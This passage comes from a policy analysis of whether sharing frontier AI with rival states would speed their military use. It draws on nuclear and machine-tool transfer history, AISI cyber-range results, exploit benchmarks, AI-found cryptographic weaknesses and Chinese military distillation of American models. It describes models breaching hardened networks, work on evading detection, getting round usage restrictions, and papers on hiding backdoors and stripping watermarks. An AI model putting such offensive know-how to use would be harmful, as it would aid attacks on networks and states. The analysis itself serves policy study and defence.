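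Arms Control Wonk (2005) notes that the deal predated International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, so Canada had India's assurance but no international inspectors to check it. The CIRUS reactor started up in 1960, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*. Its used fuel contained plutonium, but India needed a plant to separate the plutonium before it could be used in a bomb. A history posted on RallyPoint recounts that India opened such a plant at Trombay in 1964 and tested a device on 18 May 1974.

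India tested a nuclear device 18 years after the agreement and ten years after the separation plant opened. Those intervals overstate the technical difficulty, because India showed little sign of wanting a bomb in the 1950s. Its promise of peaceful use may well have been sincere at the time, but governments change their minds, and by the time India's did, the reactor had been running for years.

India called the test a "peaceful" nuclear explosion and did not admit to breaking its word. It had long insisted that "any peaceful purposes" included explosives. Documents at the National Security Archive show that Canada was already worried about a possible Indian device in 1968, and that American officials considered such a project "tantamount" to developing a weapons capability. India has since acknowledged that it was testing a weapon design, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006). A promise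 to use an AI model only for medicine and science could be read in a similar way, since much weapons research is science.

Canada stopped all nuclear cooperation with India after the test, but it could not take back the reactor. CIRUS remained India's main source of weapons plutonium until a larger reactor, Dhruva, began operating in the 1980s, and CIRUS ran until 2010. This transfer probably mattered the most of the three.

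### Machine tools and false papers

In 1980 the Soviet Union wanted machines that could cut propellers quiet enough to help submarines avoid detection. CoCom export controls barred Western suppliers from selling the machines. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1987 that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, colluded with Kongsberg, a Norwegian firm, to get the $17 million contract.

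The two companies deceived their own governments. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry (MITI) that it was selling a simpler model to a civilian facility in Leningrad for "improving the electric power utility", according to a case study by King's College London. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computer controllers were for less sophisticated machinery. The equipment went to the Baltic factory, a Leningrad shipyard, where Kongsberg configured the controllers. Kongsberg also signed a five-year service agreement.

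Toshiba Machine signed the contract in April 1981 and shipped four large machines between December 1982 and June 1983, according to a chronology by Timewell, a Japanese company. At least two were in place by the end of 1983. The machines needed hardly any conversion because the buyer had chosen them for military work.

It took Japan years to establish that Toshiba Machine's export application was false. The National Academies found that Japan's licensing system depended largely on trusting companies to describe their exports truthfully. MITI interviewed the people involved ten times, and in March 1986 reported that it had no clear grounds for suspicion. It began a full investigation only a year later, after the United States had raised the matter, and Toshiba Machine then admitted that the machines could move along nine axes rather than the two stated on its application. Japan responded by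 having officials screen applications three times, with a weekly council of senior officials for the most sensitive goods.

It is much less clear what the Soviet navy gained. The Los Angeles Times reported the usual American view, that the tools made Soviet submarines harder to detect. But propellers are only one source of a submarine's noise, and the Soviet navy's Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, was already quieter than its predecessors before the machines arrived. The machines may have helped make later submarines quieter, but nobody has published the acoustic records that would show how much. Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* describes the sale as part of a massive Soviet effort to acquire Western technology for military use. If so, the shipyard probably had other sources of help.

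### Counting nuclear programmes

Three notorious cases are too few to show how often peaceful transfers lead to weapons. Nuclear technology, unusually, has had enough recipients for researchers to estimate this.

Matthew Fuhrmann assembled data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, even when the help was apparently innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors. The likely reason is that a country with trained physicists and a working reactor expects a weapons programme to cost less.

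However, Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found that suppliers used civilian nuclear help to strengthen useful relationships, and that concern about proliferation explained very little of who received it. A country that a great power is courting may also have dangerous neighbours, and might have wanted a bomb even without the help. Statistical controls can reduce this confounding but seldom remove it.

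Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann's study with *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. Kroenig's research had linked proliferation to a much narrower category of help, made up of bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel. If that category causes most of the proliferation, a supplier can share a good deal as long as it withholds the few items essential to a weapons programme.

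In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) challenged the widespread belief that civilian nuclear power leads to nuclear weapons. Miller counted a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor running or under construction, and found 28 such countries that never pursued nuclear weapons. They included Japan, Finland and both Germanys, none of which was in a safe region. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons after 1954, only five had started an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running.

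| | With | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, by whether a power reactor was running | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that succeeded, by whether the country had an energy programme | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |

The apparent evidence against nuclear power in the second row rests on only about four weapons programmes, or 0.51 percent of 780 yearly observations. One was Iran's, which began while work on its power reactor was at a standstill. Rich industrial countries are also more likely both to build nuclear power stations and to be able to build bombs. When Miller allowed for wealth and industry, countries with energy programmes had about 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about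 seven. With so few cases, the data can't exclude a moderate effect in either direction, as Miller partly concedes, but they are evidence against a large one.

Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also bring political restraints. A country with an energy programme buys from foreign firms, accepts inspectors and has large buildings for spies to watch, so it is more likely to be caught if it tries to build a bomb. It also has more to lose if caught. When Miller was writing, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most of the others could lose their electricity supply.

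A government that wants to build a nuclear weapon in secret may do better without nuclear power stations. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq's ability to build a weapon would depend critically on getting a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq secretly pursued uranium enrichment instead, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War of 1990–91 stopped the effort.

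Fuhrmann and Miller reach opposite conclusions partly because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counted many kinds of agreements, including nuclear power agreements signed by more than twenty countries that never began building a power reactor. Miller deliberately left out research reactors such as CIRUS. Miller's result is reassuring about power stations that need foreign fuel every year, but not about a reactor like the one Canada gave, which the recipient could keep running after the supplier stopped helping.

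Shared AI can resemble either. Hosted access is like the imported fuel, and a copy of the weights is like CIRUS.

### Rules after 1974

India's test persuaded suppliers to ask for more than a promise of peaceful use. In the 1970s they founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also calls for IAEA safeguards on exports. Safeguards are reports, measurements and inspections designed to show whether nuclear material has gone missing. The United States went further in 1978 by requiring customers to accept safeguards at all their nuclear facilities, including any they had built themselves. Leventhal (2005), in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, thinks Congress would never have passed this law without the revelation that American heavy water had helped to make India's plutonium. The Suppliers Group adopted the same condition, known as full-scope safeguards, in 1992.

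Full-scope safeguards address the problem that Germany saw in Sweden's request for dye materials. If inspectors visit only the imported reactor, a country can use the imported fuel for electricity and save its own uranium for bombs, without breaking any promise about the import. Inspecting all of the country's nuclear material and facilities prevents this. The equivalent for AI would cover the recipient's own models and computers as well as the shared ones, which is a lot to ask of a rival.

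Suppliers also tried to withhold the most dangerous technology. In the 1970s the United States objected to proposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and each time it at least partly succeeded in stopping the export or obtaining stronger safeguards. It had less success in establishing a general rule. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers stop selling such technology to any state that did not already have it, but they could not agree, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). The Obama administration settled for seeking conditions in some individual agreements.

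Inspection did not stop cheating. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. The agency's analysis suggested that the country had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs by then. Iraq's enrichment programme went largely unnoticed abroad. Inspectors are good at detecting missing fuel at a reactor they visit, but much less good at finding undeclared buildings.

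Miller describes the fear of proliferation as partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because governments that expected reactors to spread the bomb worked hard to prevent it. The weak link between nuclear energy and weapons in Miller's statistics was therefore observed while civilian technology was under inspection and powerful suppliers were ready to cut off fuel. A state that shared AI without such arrangements could not expect the same result.

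### How far the comparison goes

These goods were all countable physical objects. Britain knew it had sold 55 engines, and Canada knew where its reactor stood. Even so, people later disagreed about where the Soviets' four Toshiba machines were, although the machines were huge. A supplier of model weights would not even know how many copies existed.

Copying the engine was also the slow part of the Soviet jet programme, because engineers who had a Nene still had to work out the alloys and set up a factory. Model weights can be copied without any such stage, and a supplier cannot slow the recipient down by withholding manufacturing rights. The recipient still needs a military system that can use the model, which is the equivalent of the airframe the Soviets already had.

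Model weights go out of date much sooner than jet engines or reactors, which reduces the supplier's risk. The MiG-15 was still formidable in 1951, more than four years after the first Nene engine arrived, and the CIRUS reactor was useful to India's weapons programme for decades. A shared model would give a rival an advantage only until its own laboratories caught up.

The past cases also differ from general-purpose AI in purpose. A fighter engine and a propeller-cutting machine each have one obvious military use, so officials had at least a chance of knowing what to worry about. The supplier of a general-purpose model would have to judge how long it would take to convert each of hundreds of possible uses to military ends.

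Finally, these three transfers are famous because they went wrong. Machine tools that really did go to power companies get little attention, and the 28 countries that built reactors without seeking a bomb get much less than India. Anyone reasoning from the well-known cases will therefore overestimate how often recipients turn peaceful technology into weapons. Undiscovered violations can cause the opposite error, because those transfers are counted as peaceful. If the United States had not pressed Japan in December 1986, the Toshiba machines might still be on record as equipment for an electric utility.

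## What controlled tests show about cyber, intelligence and weapons work

Converting a shared model to military use should be quickest for cyber operations, because the model writes programs and a cyber attack is a program. The Soviet engineers who copied the Nene engine had to solve problems with alloys and cracked combustion chambers, but an agency that wants a model for breaking into computers can skip that kind of work. Cyber operations are also fairly easy to test, since a government can build a practice network, set a model to attack it and count how often it gets in.

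### Breaking into a hardened network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds practice networks known as cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes an attack of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and a later version succeeded in 6. The later version also completed "Cooling Tower", which simulates the kind of industrial control system that runs physical machinery, in 3 of 10 attempts.

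AISI then spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The earlier ranges each contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none, so a model could get in only through mistakes that the range's builders didn't know they had made. AISI published the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026.

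| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin adds that the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

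The conditions of the test favoured the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

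How much these conditions matter depends on what the leader shares. Testing without safeguards is right for a rival with the weights, which could remove the safeguards, but it overstates the danger from a rival with only hosted access, which would still face them. The setup error is harder to allow for. Real attackers often begin with some access, such as a stolen password, but the twelve attempts that received help don't show how many would have succeeded without it.

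Twelve successes in a row are also a small sample. A model that succeeded four times in five would still manage twelve in a row about 7 percent of the time. All the attempts were on the same network, so they are much better evidence of how reliably the model beats Zero Energy than of how it would do against a network built by other people.

Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, tried GPT-6 Astra on its own targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but had no success against fully hardened ones. In exercises that each tested a single skill, it scored 100 percent on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94 and 85 percent respectively for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52 percent on avoiding detection, compared with 51 percent for the older model.

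Evasion matters more to a spy agency than to most thieves. A thief who has emptied an account may not care if the bank notices the next morning, but an agency that wants to read a ministry's files for a year, or keep hidden access to a power company, loses nearly everything if it is detected. Zero Energy could not measure evasion because nobody was watching for intruders.

Irregular's result also appears to conflict with OpenAI's own rating of the two Astra models. OpenAI says both have reached its "Critical" threshold, and AISI said that its results support this. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The two sets of test results may not conflict, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero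 Energy follows many good security practices but still had flaws, and Irregular's hardest targets may have had fewer.

Even with these reservations, the change since April is large. In seven months the best result went from 3 successes in 10 on a weakly defended network to 12 in 12 on a well-defended one. At the median price, attacking a thousand networks would cost $168,000, less than many governments pay for an armoured vehicle. Most of those attacks might fail, and an agency would still need people to choose the targets and interpret what it stole, but it could attack far more targets than its human hackers have time for.

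### How soon a rival would get there alone

These scores measure what a model can do, but the head start a rival would gain from sharing depends on how long it would otherwise have waited for a similar model. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so how far they trail the best closed models gives a rough measure of that wait.

AISI measured the lag in July 2026 by running models on its ranges and on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each task. The tasks tested skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works). On the short tasks GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It treats the range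 results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its cyber ability was similar to that of a closed model from February 2026, and its overall ability to that of one from December 2025. By CAISI's measure, the Chinese model was therefore about four months behind closed models in hacking and six months behind overall. If that holds for later models, sharing a frontier model's weights would give the recipient a slightly smaller head start in cyber operations than in most other work.

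In August Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, but delayed releasing its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A joint report by two US House committees describes what was probably the same model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American frontier developer found in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai's former name) could build complete exploits without human help. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to make a computer do something its owner did not allow. The developer rated the model comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release.

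"Comparable" seems generous on one common measure. Anthropic has explained that no public test of exploit-building was hard enough for Mythos Preview when the model launched. Academics soon produced some that were, including ExploitBench, which tracks how far a model gets from a flaw to a working attack.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | Vetted organisations |
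| Claude Mythos Preview | 69% | Not on general release |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | Anyone, as an open-weight model |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | Anyone, as an open-weight model |

The figures come from different testers, whose methods may differ. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's scores for its own model, GLM-5.3, and for Mythos 5. The technology site devtake reported Anthropic's scores for Mythos Preview, and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. On these numbers, GLM-5.3 had closed most of the gap with Mythos Preview in five months but still scored lower.

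GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was weaker at turning them into attacks. On a test of finding flaws and confirming that they are real, Z.ai reported 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3, its own model, and 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. On attack-building tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 in two hours, while Mythos 5 completed 181. The gap grew over the next four hours, when GLM-5.3 completed only 25 more and Mythos 5 completed 66 more. An agency with the weaker model would find plenty of flaws but need skilled people or more time to exploit them. A shared frontier model would save it that labour, which is probably a more accurate description of the benefit than "the ability to hack".

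The House report concludes that it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models trail by six months in areas such as cybersecurity. This is a modest correction, since the report's own example gives a lag of five months. It matters more that the leading models kept improving during that lag. By the time GLM-5.3 approached Mythos Preview, Anthropic had Mythos 5, and OpenAI's Astra models followed. AISI warned in July that its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open models would reproduce that spring's sudden jumps. GLM-5.3 suggests that they more or less could, but nobody yet knows how long an open model will take to beat Zero Energy.

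For a single gift of weights, these lags can replace the invented value of L in the earlier table. Suppose L is five months, and an agency needs two weeks to fit a new model into hacking tools it has already built around an older one. The agency would be ready in two weeks with the gift and in five months without it, so sharing would give it a head start of about four and a half months, which is nearly the whole lag because conversion is so quick.

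Sharing might also shorten the next lag. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai needed more training environments than its developers could build, so it used AI agents to build them. A company given a better model for this work would presumably build better environments and finish its own next model sooner.

### Codes and intercepted messages

Intelligence agencies steal messages from computers and intercept them in transit, where encryption makes them unreadable. Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to create but, as far as anyone knows, take too long to solve in practice. A model that is good at mathematics may find a faster way to solve them. In the running example, the leader offers its model for medicine and basic science, so the rival's mathematicians would be among the legitimate users.

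Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two results its researchers obtained with Mythos Preview. The first seriously weakened HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. American standards officials were considering HAWK as protection against future quantum computers. The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The second result was a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the attack worked on seven rounds of a version that normally uses ten. Neither result threatened any system in use.

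On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming error will not remove them. Users have to switch to standards based on different mathematics. These standards already exist and are not affected. The companies had planned to take several years to move their own systems but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

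The companies have not said which methods are weak or how much computing an attack would need, and they described the findings as no immediate threat to the public. The attacks could be anything from theoretical to practical. Cryptographers count an attack as a success if it is faster than trying every key, even if it would still take longer than the age of the universe, but an intelligence agency cares only about attacks that it can finish. The two companies' rush to migrate their own systems suggests that they take the practical risk seriously, though it may equally reflect a fear of what next year's models will find.

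The government's reaction supports the same conclusion. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, advised moving to the new standards immediately. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency was also secretly trying to slow AI down, an effort in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets. The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and promised more safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

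If that argument is right, sharing again gives a rival time, and in codebreaking the value of that time depends on how fast the targets change their encryption. Suppose a ministry will finish moving to the new standards in six months, and a rival with the shared model could exploit a weakness after two weeks. The rival would read the ministry's current messages for five and a half months. If it had to wait five months for its own model, it would read them for one month. Messages recorded earlier would become readable in both cases, but much of their content would be out of date by then. These numbers hold only if the weakness can be exploited in practice, which outsiders can't judge.

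A supplier also has to distinguish sharing the finding from sharing the model. The finding might fit in a few pages, and a rival that obtained them would not need a frontier model to use it. Sharing the model gives the rival a chance to reproduce the finding and to make others that the leader hasn't made. That chance depends on which version the leader shares. The December weaknesses were found with unreleased models, and the leader could share an older one.

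The most dangerous kind of result, an attack that recovers a secret key, is quick to check because anyone can run the attack and see whether the key works. An agency therefore needs no trial period to find out whether it can trust the model's answer. Results that only reduce an attack's running time on paper are harder to check, because experts have to make sure the model has proved what it appears to have proved.

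Translation and summary are less exotic, but most agencies would use the model for them much more. Adapting a shared model to this work is also quick, but sharing it adds little where the rival's own models already translate well enough. Six months of progress may matter a great deal for a hard proof but hardly at all for translating a routine phone call about a fuel delivery. It would matter more for rare languages, or for the slang and poor sound quality of real intercepts, which general tests tend to leave out.

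Imagery falls somewhere between text and hardware. A general model may recognise an airfield in an ordinary photograph, but to find a camouflaged launcher in a radar image, an army would probably have to fine-tune the model on images that its own analysts had labelled. The labelling could take years, but the army can do it before receiving a shared model, as it can with sonar recordings.

### Battle plans and weapons

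A model can write a battle plan quickly, but finding out whether the plan is any good takes much longer. Z.ai could train GLM-5.3 on hacking partly because a computer can grade the work. Before relying on an automatic grader, the company checked that it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Nobody can build a grader like that for an invasion. Officers can judge a plan on paper or test it in a war game, but the game's designers have to guess how the enemy would behave and how often trucks would break down.

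Researchers who compare human planners with a model can easily measure how long each takes and how many plans each produces. They can also ask experienced officers what share of the plans would work, which matters more than speed or volume. Fifty plans in a minute are worse than three in an hour if an officer then has to spend a day finding the few that allow for enough fuel.

Faster planning shortens an operation only to the extent that planning was causing the delay. If a staff takes 16 hours to write a plan and its brigades take three days to get into position, cutting the writing to one hour shortens the operation by about 17 percent. In air defence, where a crew may have minutes to assign missiles to targets, the same improvement could decide the outcome. But an army would want long trials before it relied on a model for that, and it could run many of them with the models it already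 has.

Shared AI takes longest to turn to military use in weapons work, because someone has to make the weapons. In a hypothetical 36-month missile project, design takes 6 months, manufacturing 10 and testing 20. If a frontier model halved the design time and changed nothing else, designers with the shared model would finish in 3 months. Without it, they would work at the old speed for 5 months, until their own country had an equivalent model, and then finish the remaining month's work in half a month. Sharing the model would therefore bring the missile forward by two and a half months in a project of about three years.

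This example probably understates the benefit for some weapons. Models can run simulations that replace part of the testing, and may help a factory find faults in its production line. The example also assumes that the army starts from nothing. A drone already in service may need only better software to recognise its targets, much as the Soviet airframe needed only an engine. Conversion would then take as long as a software project plus some test flights, and the shared AI would be worth more.

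Most public concern about AI and weapons is about a different danger, that a model could help someone with little training make a weapon they could not have made alone. The natural way to study this is to give one group a model and another only the internet, then compare how they do on the same task. A written exam measures whether the model's explanations are accurate, while practical work with a harmless substitute for the dangerous product can show whether people manage to follow them, which is where beginners often fail. But a study of beginners has limited bearing on a rival state, which already employs weapons scientists. The leader needs to know how much faster the model makes an expert team with a budget and a workshop.

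We cannot answer that question from the cyber scores. AISI says its comparison of open and closed models supports no conclusions about abilities outside cyber. The claim that conversion is slow for weapons is inferred from the steps of the work, rather than measured as in the Zero Energy result. The inference is fairly safe for a new missile or submarine, but much less safe for swarms of cheap drones, where the hardware is simple and most of the capability comes from software.

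### When the defender has the same model

All of these tests measure an attacker against a target that doesn't change. If the model is shared, both states have it, and the leader can use its copy to find and fix flaws that the rival would otherwise exploit. Software makers are already doing this on a large scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports, from a speech by the head of the NCSC, that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month that autumn.

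AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to repair their systems with the best closed models before attackers get something equivalent. A state that shared its newest model at once would lose that time. Suppose the model can find 100 serious flaws in the leader's networks and the leader can repair 20 a month. A rival given the model on the first day could look for all 100, but after four months only 20 would be left. This is a good argument for sharing an older model, and a stronger one than Rolls-Royce had for selling the Nene, because a hacker can't use a repaired flaw, whatever model they have.

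Having the same model does not make the two sides equal, though. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker who accidentally breaks the target's computers loses an opportunity, whereas a hospital that lets an AI agent rewrite its network may lose its patient records. Defenders also have to repair every machine, because an attacker needs only one that they missed.

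Records of actual attacks are a useful check on the test scores. In September and early November, officials had seen no rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. By late November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but none used a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far the models seem to have made familiar kinds of attack easier. The most skilled state hackers are the least likely to appear in these records, because they try hardest to stay hidden.

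Sharing would also weaken the leader's offence. The rival could use the model to fix security flaws in the computer systems of its ministries and shipyards, which the leader's spies may have been reading for years. A defence ministry would count this as a loss even if the rival never attacked anyone. How the losses compare depends on whose systems are older and who repairs them faster, and a model's test score measures neither. A bank can update its servers in a few days, but a power station may run control software that its operators can change only during a planned shutdown. A state that shared a model capable of beating the Cooling Tower test would have to wait for many such shutdowns before its own copy gave it much protection.

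## How Chinese state and military bodies have used commercial models

Tests on practice networks measure what a model can do, but an army may never use it, or may try and fail. The public record of actual use is fullest for China. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and the country's security services can download foreign open-weight models, buy Chinese ones and, by getting round the suppliers' rules, use hosted American ones. The evidence comes from research papers, purchase notices and the records of American AI companies. Only the company records contain evidence of action against a real target, and outsiders can't inspect them.

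### An army chatbot built on Llama

The first widely reported case involved Llama, Meta's open-weight model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of it for military intelligence work. They had described the resulting model, ChatBIT, in a paper that June. Meta said the use was unauthorised because its licence barred military applications.

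The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a small version of Llama, with 13 billion weights, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a head of AI research at Meta, doubted that so little data could add much. Her doubt is reasonable, though Meta had an obvious interest in playing the case down. A few people with a handful of graphics processors could do this work, and nobody has shown that any military unit adopted ChatBIT.

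Meta first released Llama in February 2023, so the researchers needed at most 16 months to obtain the model, adapt it and publish. That puts an upper limit on the time needed to build a prototype, but it doesn't show how long a working system would take.

### Papers on distillation

Customers of a hosted model receive only its answers, but Chinese military researchers have used such answers to train other models, a technique called distillation. In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, according to *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Aaj TV. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases with military links.

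In the clearest case, researchers at PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing wanted a model that could summarise source code, so that programmers could see what software did without reading all of it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was good at this, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They therefore collected GPT-3.5's summaries of code, trained a domestic model on them, and designed that model to run entirely inside military networks. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, quotes their finding that the two models' summaries did not differ significantly in accuracy, completeness or concision.

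The unit used hosted access to gain a capability it could keep, though only for one narrow task. The unit's role is uncertain. Reuters describes it as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because that force's unit numbers begin with 96.

The benefit of distilling GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, had also largely disappeared by the time the paper appeared in 2025, because the unit could by then have downloaded a stronger Chinese model instead. Cheung points out that Chinese journals take one or two years to publish, so the papers describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. He reads them as a minimum for what the PLA can do now. That seems right for its skill at distillation, but the papers are a poor guide to how much it still needs American models.

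Most of the papers that sound more warlike have no stated connection with American AI. Distillation is also the standard way to shrink a model to fit on a small computer, and the army can start with a large model of its own. Reuters and Cheung discuss work with a stated connection to American AI together with work that has none, although only the first kind bears on what an American supplier gave away.

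| Institution | What it trained | Model it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | A code summariser for closed military networks | GPT-3.5 |
| North University of China | A text classifier for monitoring social media | Claude 3 Haiku |
| Xidian University, with a People's Armed Police laboratory | A language model with better reasoning | OpenAI's InstructGPT |
| PLA National University of Defence Technology | An image model small enough for drones | No American model named |
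| PLA Academy of Military Sciences | A target-recognition model for tactical hardware | No American model named |
| China Electronics Technology Group | Face recognition for street cameras | Apparently Chinese models |

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write artificial training examples for a classifier, although Anthropic does not offer the model in China. They proposed that the classifier could help to monitor and moderate social media, but the proposal does not show that censors have used it. Training on a commercial model's output, known as distillation, is common in academic research, and most people consider it legitimate, according to Toner's (2026) testimony to the US Senate.

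The team at Xidian University put more work into its data, asking InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, for eight answers to each question and correcting the weaker ones by hand. Distillation takes skilled labour as well as an account, and such corrections can make a student model better than its teacher on the questions people have checked.

The drone model would analyse live video and help with navigation and targeting after the aircraft lost its radio link. The Academy of Military Sciences ran its target-recognition model in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Both studies show the kind of preparation that would increase the head start the PLA would get from a shared model, in this case putting a large model's abilities onto hardware that can go to sea. Neither shows that an American model helped the PLA.

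Cheung also sees a deliberate effort to copy American models without detection, but his evidence for this is weaker. One paper he cites, from the University of Science and Technology of China, is about hiding a backdoor in a model that several parties train together. It uses distillation, but not to copy a model such as ChatGPT. Another study he describes is more relevant because it covers removing watermarks while keeping the abilities a model has learned from its teacher model. Its authors were affiliated with the PLA's Cyberspace Force and Information Engineering University. Three of Cheung's footnotes also appear to be in the wrong places, including the one for the Claude paper.

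China's foreign ministry and the PLA did not reply to Reuters about the papers. The government has rejected the wider accusation that Chinese companies extract American models' abilities, calling it AI "hegemonism" and arguing that American firms do similar things. That rejection does not dispute the papers, which Chinese researchers published under their own names.

### What the PLA has asked to buy

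Purchase notices are closer to evidence of actual use than papers are, because someone has to fund the purchase. Since early 2025, most of the commercial models named in these notices have been Chinese. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents over six months for tools based on DeepSeek, whose open-weight models became popular across China in 2025. The platform that carries the documents posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, so these were a very small part of the PLA's procurement. Reuters checked the work in October 2025 and could not verify all the tenders, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

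The two House committees' joint report, released in November 2026, added more recent notices. According to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarised it, the PLA had asked for the following:

| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model to adapt and run on an office network | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for developing an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen and DeepSeek |
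| May 2026 | Models for building software and AI agents, on a network with no internet | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A cyber range supporting "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | DeepSeek |

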